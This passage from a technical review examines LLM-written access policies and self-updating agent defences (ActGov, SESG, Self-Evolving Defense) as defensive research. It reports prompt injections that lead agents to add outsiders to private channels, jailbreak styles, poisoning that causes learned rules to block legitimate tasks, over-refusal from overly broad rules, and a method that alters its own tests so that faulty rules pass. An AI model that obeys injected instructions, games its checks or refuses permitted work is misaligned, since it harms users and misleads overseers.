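1. The sentence forbids something, but the code has no active `deny` rule, only a general default of refusal.
2. A condition such as "for their team" disappears, so the rule covers every team.
3. "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
4. The code has no default. A request that matches no rule then gets the answer "undefined", which some systems treat as permission.

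The first failure does no harm if there are no other rules, because the default still blocks the forbidden action. It becomes dangerous when another rule permits the action, for example to all medical staff, and no `deny` rule overrides it.

| Result | Direct prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions with an active deny rule | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions present | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
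| Status conditions present | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Passed all automatic checks, 77 sentences that both methods attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Passed all automatic checks, all 372 sentences | 15.3% | 50.3% |

The direct prompt therefore got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong and left out 60% of ownership conditions and 44% of status conditions. There were only eight prohibitions, five ownership conditions and nine status conditions, so the results show that these errors happen but give little idea of how often. The last row mostly reflects how many sentences each method attempted, since the direct prompt produced code for 77 sentences and the structured method for 206. The rise from 74.0% to 90.9% is a better measure of the improvement in quality.

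Even that figure makes the structured method look better than it is. The method scored perfectly on ownership and status partly because it searches for the same omissions that the evaluation counts. It also changes its own tests. If a test request that should be denied meets all the conditions in the rule, the system treats the test as faulty and alters the request. Suppose a sentence lets nurses read prescriptions during business hours, and the rule leaves out the hours. A nurse's request at midnight would expose the mistake, but the system might change the nurse to a clerk, and the test would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that a rule can pass their checks without fully matching the intended meaning.

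An earlier version of the tool that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) present in *Prose2Policy (P2P)* produced code that compiled for 95.3% of the sentences it accepted. When a language model wrote the tests, 82.2% of the compiled policies allowed a request that they should allow, compared with 62.1% when a rule-based program wrote them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mainly blame the tests for the failures, which is plausible but means that neither figure measures how many policies were correct. At least 97% refused a request that they should refuse, but a policy that refuses everything would also pass that test.

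### Amazon's cloud and newer models

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, found the same gap between valid and correct code in policies for Amazon's cloud. They gave GPT-4 a total of 100 lists, each with 35 to 180 requests marked as allowed or denied, and asked for a policy to match each list. All 100 policies were valid, but on average they gave the right result for only 83.8% of the listed requests, even though the prompts included the right answers.

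GPT-4 then wrote 47 policies from loose English descriptions. Most of them permitted some requests that the original policy refused and refused others that the original permitted. The Amazon study used the stricter test for these 47 policies, because it compared all the requests that two policies permit instead of trying a few examples. The researchers also inspected the policies, found them too broad and blamed the vague descriptions. Most of the policies were more precise when the descriptions were more structured. Both this study and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's suggest that much of the difficulty is in working out what the English means.

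Newer models write almost perfectly valid code but still make many wrong decisions. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write policies for 228 real software projects, using each project's code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. Two other models wrote test requests with the expected decisions:

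| Policy language | Decisions that matched the tests |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The tests involved more complicated decisions in some languages than in others. More than 80% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while over a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. Reviewers found that between 3% and 9% of the sampled tests were wrong, so some of the mismatches came from errors in the tests rather than in the policies.

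Between 41% and 56% of the policies written by the projects' own developers also failed validation, although in at least one project the only problem was a missing configuration file. So a company deciding whether to use a model should compare the model's rules with the ones its staff actually write.

One of the projects, a photo-sharing app, shows how a rule can widen unnoticed. The developers' policy let one named user view an album called DoePublicPhotos, but the generated policy let every signed-in user view it. The material given to the models did not include the user's name. Mostofa and colleagues count the change as an improvement, and the album's name suggests they may be right. But the models that wrote the tests used the same material, so the generated policy would have passed even if the developers had meant to admit only that one person.

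### Why mistakes tend to widen access

A permit rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so leaving one out can't make the rule stricter. Suppose a hospital has 50 nurses and 400 patients, and each nurse looks after 8 patients. A rule for the assigned nurse permits 50 × 8 = 400 nurse-patient pairs. Without the word "assigned", the rule covers any nurse and permits 50 × 400 = 20,000 pairs.

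Models can also make the names in a rule too general. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) gives the example of a request for access to project files, which are all in a folder called "project-data". A model might permit access to everything whose name begins with "project-".

Some mistakes restrict access. If a model leaves out an entire permit rule, the default refuses requests that should be allowed. But the people who lose access usually complain, and someone corrects the mistake. People who have too much access may never notice, so permissive mistakes are more likely to stay in place.

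A compiler catches mistakes of form. Cedar's validator, for example, rejects a rule that uses a customer's years of membership without first checking that the customer has such a record. A rule with a missing condition can still compile. A repair loop that reports only compiler errors could even encourage such omissions, since deleting the condition that causes an error is one way to make the code compile.

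### Letting the model only propose

One response is to let a model write rules without the authority to put them into effect. AutoCedar, which Vatsa and Shome's team built around Cedar, defines what the policy should do before a model writes it. A model translates each requirement into a small condition, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the conditions one at a time. The system combines them into *floors*, which are requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow. A *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, then checks the finished policy against both.

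As a test, the researchers removed the embargo rule from the album policy by hand. The solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar turned this into an instruction to tighten the policy and attached the counterexample.

AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178 of 200 cases with a known correct policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. AutoCedar finished 197 of the cases, and every finished policy passed its checks, but 19 were still wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. Of those 19 policies, 17 had to permit something that the correct policy refused. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes reviewers would catch.

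*Policy critics* are a looser version of the same idea. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a model that turns an agent's instructions into Cedar rules, with automatic checks and a second model to look for faults in the rules. AutoCedar's designers point out that such checks cover general faults, like conflicting rules, but do not compare the policy with a separately approved target for each requirement.

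### ActGov

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, apply the approach to AI agents that face prompt injections. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, for example to send an email or pay a bill, ActGov checks the action before it takes effect. The rules come from a process that finishes before the agent goes into service:

1. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks.
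2. The model revises the rules over several rounds. Normal tasks that the rules block reveal where they are too strict, and attacks that succeed reveal what is missing.
3. A solver called Z3 checks each new version against security *invariants*, which are statements that must hold in every situation. If it finds a violation, the rules go back for revision.
4. Administrators review the final rules, which then stay fixed.

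While the agent is working, ActGov checks each action much as VEPA does. A language model supplies some of the facts, such as where the recipient's address came from, and an ordinary program applies the rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents must follow some instructions from outside material while ignoring malicious ones. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

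| Benchmark | Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, built for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov, built for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

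On familiar kinds of work, ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks but also kept the agent from completing roughly one task in six. With rules built for the other benchmark, it stopped every attack, but mainly by preventing the agent from doing much. Some of the rules are very specific, which helps explain why the agent could do so little. One stops the agent from checking a bank balance before paying a bill unless the task requires it. A company that adds new tools or gives its agent new kinds of work would therefore need to rebuild the rules.

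On AgentDyn, a fully automatic version with no human review let through at most 0.7% of attacks, but the agent completed only 28% to 53% of the unattacked tasks, depending on which model drafted the rules. This version had fewer rounds of revision and less data, so the drop in completed tasks cannot be attributed to the lack of human review alone. The researchers also adjusted the prompts for revising the rules during the main experiments, so human involvement there went beyond review.

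Attackers can influence the drafting because the attack records include text they wrote. The prompt tells the drafting model that evidence from attacks may remove permissions but never grant them. This principle is sensible, but the model may not follow it, so the protection depends on the solver and the administrators catching any permission granted on such evidence. Even a model that follows the principle could write rules that forbid too much, and an attacker might provoke such rules to disrupt the agent's work.

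### What a solver proves

For each invariant, Z3 searches for a situation r and a decision v that satisfy

Possible(r) and Policy(r, v) and not Invariant(r, v)

The solver looks for a situation in which the policy's decision breaks the invariant. In the example of the company with the email agent, a model might draft a rule that allows a file to go to anyone inside the company or on the list of trusted recipients. The invariant is that no confidential file leaves the company. The solver would find a counterexample in which a confidential file is addressed to the trusted accounting firm. If the model then adds a condition that files going outside must not be confidential, no counterexample remains.

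This example has three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible situations, which a person could check by hand. Forty such facts would give about a trillion situations. A solver can cover them all without listing them, so its result is much stronger than a successful set of tests.

But the solver cannot check whether the invariants are the right ones, just as ENTRUST's model checker could not check whether its requirements were right. AutoCedar's 19 wrong policies all met their targets, but those targets did not match what was wanted.

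A policy that refuses every action satisfies any invariant that only forbids actions. ActGov's rules could therefore pass the solver's checks and still leave an agent able to complete only one task in ten. AutoCedar addresses this with floors, which list what the policy must allow.

The proof also assumes that the facts about each action are accurate. If an injection causes ActGov's language model to attribute the attacker's address to the user, the rules may allow the email, and the solver's result will be correct but based on a false fact.

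People therefore have to check the invariants and the rules, but they don't do so reliably. In a user study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, participants reviewed changes to access policies. On the hardest part, they were right 39% of the time when they read the code and 93% when they had a summary of the requests that the policy permitted. A language model helped simplify the summary, but a program compared it with the exact set of permitted requests and rejected it if the two differed too much. An administrator who approves generated rules should have this kind of summary, because a model's unchecked explanation may leave out the same condition that its rule leaves out.

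### What strict rules cost

In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) measured how much useful work is lost under five increasingly strict sets of rules. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools and deliberately inserted faults and unsafe calls. No language model wrote the rules or made the calls, so the experiment does not measure the quality of rules written by language models.

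| Rules in force | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Correct format required | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Plus limits on arguments, costs and number of calls | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Plus approval for risky calls and removal of secrets from outputs | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

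Violation prevention rose from 0 to 0.681 while task success fell from 0.356 to 0.067. Each row covers 45 runs, so completed tasks fell from 16 to 6 and then to 3. The last change was not statistically significant for either measure.

A few wrongly blocked calls can stop many tasks from finishing because most tasks need several calls. If a guardrail blocks 6.7% of harmless calls at random and one block is enough to stop a task, a task with ten calls has a 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50% chance of finishing. But the experiment probably overstates how many ordinary tasks would fail, because Sigdel and Baral set their system to make 20% of eligible calls unsafe, and blocking one of those can also prevent a task from finishing.

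The lists of allowed and forbidden tools prevented none of the unsafe calls. Almost all the protection came with the limits on arguments, costs and calls, such as a rule that an agent may write files only inside its own workspace. A policy written by a language model could therefore list all the right tools but lack most of the protection if the model left out these limits.

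## A commercial guardrail retrained by a team of AI agents

An administrator can read an access rule before it takes effect, but many guardrails are trained models with no rules to read. Their behaviour comes from their training examples, so an AI system that writes the examples controls much of the safety configuration. AI agents have done this work since April 2026 at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents' system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), and six of the updates it has made.

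The guardrail is a small, 1.7-billion-parameter language model that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. The version that Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 was trained on about 200,000 examples, most of them produced by the company's security staff. SESG adds examples when a new threat gets past the guardrail. The threat may be new in form, such as a request for explosives in classical Chinese, or in content, such as betting advice, which the guardrail had not been trained to block.

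### One round of retraining

A round starts with a person. For gambling, a bank might report that the guardrail is letting through requests for betting tips. SESG also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data, and sends staff any group of at least 30 similar ones. Staff decide whether the group is a new kind of harm or a harmless change in what people ask about. If it is harmful, they describe what to block and what to allow, and attach at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.

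A generation agent then spends about five hours turning this evidence into roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 write the examples, partly because a single model would refuse some of the requests. The harmless examples for gambling cover closely related topics, such as how banks can detect illegal money flows, because the guardrail might otherwise learn to block every mention of gambling. For a new jailbreak, the agent works out how the trick changes a text and makes the same changes to plain requests that staff have already labelled.

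A validation agent checks each label against the staff's description and returns faulty examples to the generation agent. It then keeps 50% to 70% of the batch, choosing examples based on the current guardrail's mistakes. Its work takes about three hours.

A training agent takes about six hours to produce a new guardrail. It starts each time from the same base model and uses all the examples kept so far, old and new. It then tests the result and follows a fixed rule based on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100:

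- If the score on the new threat is below 90, the generation agent writes new examples.
- If the score is at least 95, and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points since the previous version, the new guardrail goes into service.
- In all other cases, an extra training stage of about eight hours concentrates on the remaining mistakes, and the agent repeats the test.

If a threat fails twice, staff take over.

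### Speed and accuracy

A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, which two of the six published rounds needed. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each threat and could handle three or four a month. SESG closed 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June 2026. The 15 include only threats that somebody noticed and confirmed, so the figure does not measure how much harmful traffic still gets through.

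The accuracy results all use F1:

F1 = 100 × 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + wrongly blocked)

For example, Sangfor has a test set for role-play jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request by asking the model to play a character. The set has 1,260 harmful conversations and 643 harmless ones. The original guardrail caught 1,227 of the harmful ones, missed 33 and wrongly blocked 430 harmless ones. Its F1 was therefore 100 × 2,454 / (2,454 + 33 + 430), or about 84.

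The guardrail got that score despite blocking two thirds of the harmless conversations, because F1 doesn't count the harmless conversations a guardrail correctly lets through. Blocking everything in this test set would have scored 80. F1 also depends on the share of conversations that are harmful. After SESG's role-play update, the guardrail caught 97.7% of the harmful conversations and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 98. If only one conversation in a hundred were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 53.

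| Threat | F1 before any update | F1 when learned | F1 after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Requests written as equations | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

These large improvements did not weaken the guardrail's general screening. Over the six updates, its scores rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.24 points on the other.

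Ming and colleagues also tested the guardrail on attacks that other researchers had published, to check that it had not merely learned the style of Sangfor's traffic. It had an F1 score of 92.36 on LogicBreak, which disguises requests as formal logic. That test contains only harmful requests, so the guardrail could not wrongly block anything, and the score means it missed about 71 of the 500 attacks.

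### When a guardrail helps choose its own training data

The validation agent uses the currently deployed guardrail to choose which new examples to keep. The guardrail judges each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or if the guardrail's average confidence is 80% or less. The agent keeps all the hard examples but only some of the easy ones, so the training set stays small.

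But on an unfamiliar threat, a guardrail tends to make mostly one kind of mistake. On role-play, the original version caught 97.38% of harmful conversations but blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 42.58% of harmful conversations and blocked 17.79% of harmless ones. (Sangfor picked some of the harmless test conversations because the guardrail had wrongly flagged them, so it probably blocked a smaller share of harmless conversations in ordinary traffic.) The hard examples are therefore mostly harmless for role-play and mostly harmful for gambling, and a new version trained only on them can overcorrect.

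To correct this, SESG adds one easy example for every four hard ones under the label that the guardrail handles worse, and one for every two under the label it handles better. The totals that Ming and colleagues report for gambling imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would then have added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740 examples. The resulting set still has more than twice as many harmful examples as harmless ones, but it is less lopsided than the hard examples alone.

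Ming and colleagues compared this mixture with three alternatives:

| Examples used | Gambling: harmful caught | Gambling: harmless blocked | Role-play: harmful caught | Role-play: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SESG's mixture | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| SESG's proportions reversed | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

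Reversing the proportions did the most damage where the original guardrail had been stronger. The new version blocked more harmless gambling conversations and missed more harmful role-play. Using only hard examples was even worse, though perhaps not by as much as Ming and colleagues report. They give an F1 of 89.37 for role-play, a loss of 9 points, but the error rates in the table imply an F1 of about 93.6, a loss of 5 points.

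SESG's mixture was hardly better than using all 4,000 examples. The difference was 9 of the 756 test conversations on gambling and almost nothing on role-play. The correction mainly solves a problem that the selection creates. A company able to train on the whole batch could avoid the problem by not letting the guardrail affect the selection.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a jailbreak detector that retrained itself every week. People labelled the first month of data, and the detector labelled the rest. When it learned from all the traffic, it caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, the same as with human labels. When it learned only from the half of the traffic it was least certain about, it caught 97.8%, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained.

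SESG's guardrail has less influence than that detector because it affects which examples the agent keeps but not their labels. A confident mistake by the guardrail can lead the validation agent to keep a correctly labelled example, whereas the same mistake by a self-labelling detector becomes a false label. A similar problem arises when one classifier is both filter and judge, because a blind spot shared by both roles goes undetected.

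### Threats that look like ordinary traffic

For comparison, Ming and colleagues chose *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a guardrail that updates itself without waiting for a person. It measures how far each input is from its training data and retrains lightly on those that are unusually distant. When Yang, Fu and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak, it typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85. But they used only real jailbreaks for these updates, so the tests do not show what happens when an unusual but harmless prompt triggers an update.

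The method fails when harmful content looks ordinary. One of Sangfor's examples, in unremarkable wording, advises people to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. AdaptiveGuard never updated itself on dangerous safety advice or false territorial claims, and scored 70.05 and 18.80 on them, respectively. On the other four threats it scored between 86.35 and 94.49, compared with 96.24 to 98.20 for SESG's final version. It got those scores after Ming and colleagues gave it SESG's full set of examples for the four threats, because its own detector flagged only 20% to 60% of them.

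This comparison is partly between an automatic detector and people, because SESG learned about the two kinds of misinformation from somebody confirming that they were threats, and AdaptiveGuard had no such help. The self-labelling detector that Piet and colleagues built also did badly without help, catching only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. A separate monitor, which tried suspicious prompts with other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%.

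### How permitted drops can add up

SESG's release rule compares each new version only with the one before it. Suppose the guardrail scores 98 on some threat, and each of the next six updates lowers the score by the permitted 5 points. Every update passes, yet the score falls 30 points to 68. The requirement to score at least 95 does not prevent this, because it applies only to the newest threat.

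SESG's score on classical Chinese, the first threat it learned, fell by 0.41 points over five later updates. The rule would have allowed a drop of 25 points, from 96.65 to 71.65, which is lower than the score before SESG had learned anything about that threat. The largest drop in one update on any threat SESG had already learned was 0.83 points, for gambling. SESG's score on one public benchmark fell by 3.99 points in the fourth update and recovered most of the loss in the fifth.

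The most likely reason is that each version is retrained on all the old examples. A study of medical software, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), supports this explanation. In one simulation, a developer's updates gradually got worse. When the regulator allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points from the last approved version, accuracy fell from about 79% to 72%. When each update had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, accuracy stayed at about 78%. In another simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of data, as SESG does, and accuracy did not fall under either policy.

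Sangfor would therefore face a greater risk if it began discarding old examples to save on training. The fifth update also involved some luck. The score for classical Chinese had fallen to 93.76, which the rule allows, before the extra training stage raised it to 96.41. SESG ran that stage only because the score for role-play, the new threat, was below 95.

Other self-updating systems have similar rules. The system in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) also tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points on earlier tests. The document classifier in *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. Its owner lists the most important document categories, and any fall in F1 on one of them blocks the update, as does a fall on a fixed test set that the classifier never trains on. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 60% of the training examples for one important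 category, its F1 fell from 61 to 35 and the check rejected the update.

A strict limit can still fail if the measurements are noisy. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated updates that lowered a score by 2.2 points when the limit was 2. A rule that relied on the measured score, as SESG's does, accepted about 41% of them, while one that required strong statistical evidence accepted fewer than 3%. But when they tried the stricter rule on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every update because the tests were too small to prove that any was safe. Some of Sangfor's tests are also small, including the one for dangerous safety advice, which has only 184 conversations.

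The accumulation is easier to prevent. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each version with a fixed reference or limiting the total decline. For SESG, the reference could be the guardrail's score on a threat when it first learned to detect it. The gambling score, which started at 98.61, could then never fall below 93.61, no matter how many updates followed.

### Why a person still confirms each threat

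SESG could start a round by itself whenever it found a group of unusual conversations. Ming and colleagues chose to keep the human confirmation because it keeps the evidence clean and makes the system hard to poison. SESG expands about 30 examples into 4,000, so a mistake at the start spreads widely. The validation agent would probably not catch the mistake, because it judges the new examples by the same description that the generation agent used to write them.

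Outsiders can influence this evidence through what they type into a customer's chatbot or post on the forums where Sangfor's staff look for new attacks. An attacker might send dozens of similar messages about a harmless subject, hoping the guardrail will learn to block it. Systems that automatically learn from attacks by writing rules instead of training examples carry the same risk. With SESG, the attacker must also persuade a staff member that the subject is harmful.

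After that, the checks are mostly automatic. Ming and colleagues write that people act only to confirm a threat or take over a failed case, but they also mention a "release review", so it is unclear whether a person approves each new version. Sangfor can easily discard a bad version, because the next one starts again from the base model. Bad examples are harder to remove, because once the agents accept them, they go into every later version until someone finds and deletes them and retrains the guardrail.

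Staff also decide what "harmful" means. Sangfor's ten categories follow the content laws of the place where the guardrail operates, and they include terrorism, cybercrime and damage to the national reputation. The same 16-hour process could train the guardrail to block a new type of fraud or a newly banned political opinion.

SESG failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the models that write the examples, which are weak in such languages. Using three models did not help, because they shared the weakness. SESG can extend the guardrail only to threats that these models can imitate well, so attackers have a reason to look for threats the models imitate poorly. The test exposed the failure because Sangfor builds its tests mainly from real traffic, not from the models' examples. After two attempts, the threat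 went to the staff.

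## A defence that learns rules from attacks and learns them too broadly

At Sangfor, a person confirms each new threat before the guardrail learns from it. Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, leaves that decision to a language model. Each time an attack on an AI agent succeeds, SED writes a rule against it and uses the rule in later tasks. SED stops most attacks, but its rules can also block legitimate work, and an attacker can deliberately cause this.

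### How an attack becomes a rule

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe a loop that starts whenever the agent finishes a task:

1. A language model acts as judge. It reads the user's request, the agent's actions and the results from its tools, and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If not, the loop ends.
2. If so, a rule writer, also a language model, turns the episode into at most three rules. Each rule has a scope, a list of warning signs and a list of responses.
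3. An organiser compares the new rules with similar old ones. It can merge two rules or write a more general rule that covers a whole family.
4. Before each later task, SED picks the three rules most relevant to the request and adds them to the agent's system prompt, along with the general rules that cover them.

SED doesn't require retraining the agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, SED reduced successful prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49% to 0.42%, and the agent completed as many tasks as before when it wasn't under attack. Le and colleagues also tested SED against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that revises its prompts after each response, and the attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 7.8%.

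Much of this protection comes from generalising. When SED showed the agent only records of earlier attacks, X-Teaming succeeded 19.7% of the time. Turning the records into rules lowered the rate to 14.0%, and organising the rules into families lowered it to 7.8%. A defence limited to the exact attacks it had seen would be much weaker, so making every rule as narrow as possible is not a good fix for overly broad ones.

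### One successful attack

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, used SED's learning process against its users. They worked in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, with a Nemotron model as the agent. They hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful.

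The rule writer produced a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe, whoever asked for them, when it should have told the agent to ignore only those that come from outside material. Noor and Jiang then stopped SED from learning anything more and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a colleague at the user's request. They repeated the experiment ten times.

The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks without the poisoned episode, but only 18 of 50 after it, and all ten runs did worse than before. The comparison runs also had a SED memory, which included a lesson from an ordinary injection, so the loss came from the poisoned episode rather than from learning rules in general.

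Four unrelated tasks were unaffected. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, whereas it had succeeded in all six against an agent without SED's rules. A company that tracked only successful attacks would therefore conclude that its defence was working perfectly.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second set of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 36% in the first, and all the tasks involved a single kind of action. But one poisoned episode was enough to cause the effect in every run, and further ones did not make the rule broader. The success rate recovered to about 60–65% during later harmless use, but SED never deleted the rule, and the agent still had trouble adding several people at once.

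Outsiders can also provoke adaptive access controllers into locking out honest users, but those controllers react to an apparent violation, whereas SED reacted to a real attack. SED's judge made no mistake, but its rule writer left out a condition, as language models also do when they write access policies. This omission makes a permission grant too much access and a prohibition block too much work.

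Better instructions may not be enough to prevent this. SED's prompt already includes an instruction to write rules that target one particular vulnerability rather than a broad category. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a similar defence that instead instructs its rule writer to produce the smallest set of general security principles, which probably encourages broader rules.

SED also has no way to learn that a rule is too broad. It changes its rules only in response to the judge's verdict on harm, and it stores nothing from harmless or refused tasks. If the agent wrongly refuses an invitation, the rule stays the same.

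### Which agents are vulnerable

The attack works only if the agent follows the injected instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang tested several models with two injections, one in the Slack workspace and one in a banking application. Nemotron followed the injected instruction in 15 of 16 attempts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never followed it, nor did DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a separate banking test.

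This limit is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who wants to disable one of an agent's abilities needs only one successful injection that involves that ability. Kimi K3 resisted these two injections, but when Le and colleagues tested it without a defence on other simulated business tasks, it followed between 26% and 41% of the injections.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and all failed. They tried to get their own text into a stored rule, crowd out a useful rule, mislead the organiser, convince the judge with forged records of harm, and hide a harmful act by splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The forged records did not fool the judge in any of the ten cases, because it relied on the agent's actions and not on claims in documents. It also recognised the harm in all three split acts. These tests are small, but they suggest the judge is harder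 to mislead than the rule writer.

### False alarms without an attacker

The judge can still make mistakes by itself. Noor and Jiang found that it sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. These false alarms go to the rule writer just as real attacks do, and the resulting rules can block similar legitimate actions. Noor and Jiang call this *self-poisoning*. They did not measure how often it happens.

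Le and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless versions of similar tasks. SED learned 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes, and the researchers then froze the rules and tested the agent on harmless tasks. Over-refusal rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the agent's score fell from 66.9 to 64.7. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1. Some of those tasks had a legitimate goal but a suspicious method, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled them harmful, and the new rules blocked similar tasks.

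The last drop is small, but it would probably matter more in a real deployment. Successful attacks are rare there, so most of the judge's alarms could be false, as with Shire and Kim's injection detector. If so, SED would learn more rules from false alarms than from real attacks.

SED's good result on AgentDojo may not reflect this risk. According to Noor and Jiang, the published code for that test used the benchmark's answer key to choose which episodes SED should learn from, so false alarms could not have produced any rules. This is hard to reconcile with Le and colleagues' statement that the judge never sees the benchmark's labels. In their own experiments, Noor and Jiang used SED's judge to choose the episodes, because no answer key exists in real use.

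One way to limit the damage is to stop SED from learning after a while. In a test with GLM-5.2 as the agent, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence and 9.4% when SED kept learning. When SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, the rate was 13.4%, so the early rules provided most of the benefit. SED's library for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, contained only 12 rules. A company could have someone read a library of that size before freezing it, much as ActGov's administrators review its rules before the agent goes into service.

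### Testing each rule before saving it

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first gives the rule writer a matched harmless example along with the attack, such as a user's own request to add a colleague. The second is a write gate that tests each new rule on legitimate requests:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same general type as the attack. They include adding one person, adding several people, and inviting insiders and outsiders.
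2. A program checks whether the rule covers an action without any condition about who asked for it. A model also checks whether the rule would block the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad, the rule writer narrows it, and the gate tests it again. This can happen twice.
4. The gate accepts a narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack. If no version passes both tests, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and records the problem.

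| Condition | Legitimate tasks completed, Nemotron | Legitimate tasks completed, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the write gate | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

The injection still failed every time with either remedy, so neither weakened the protection. Both clearly helped, but the results do not show which is better. The two differed by only three tasks out of 50 on Nemotron, and their order was reversed on gpt-oss-120b.

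The gate doesn't require anyone to supply an example, and it also covers more variations. With the gate, Nemotron added several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten when the rule writer was given a single harmless example.

In the ten Nemotron runs, 15 of the 25 proposed rules needed no change. Of the other ten, the rule writer successfully narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The gate saved that rule anyway, because it is set to put protection ahead of useful work when a rule can't preserve both. A company could instead send such rules to a person.

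Even when a rule included the right exception, the agent sometimes still refused legitimate requests that closely resembled the attack. A gate that examines only the text of a rule would miss this, so Noor and Jiang suggest also checking how a new rule changes the agent's behaviour before saving it.

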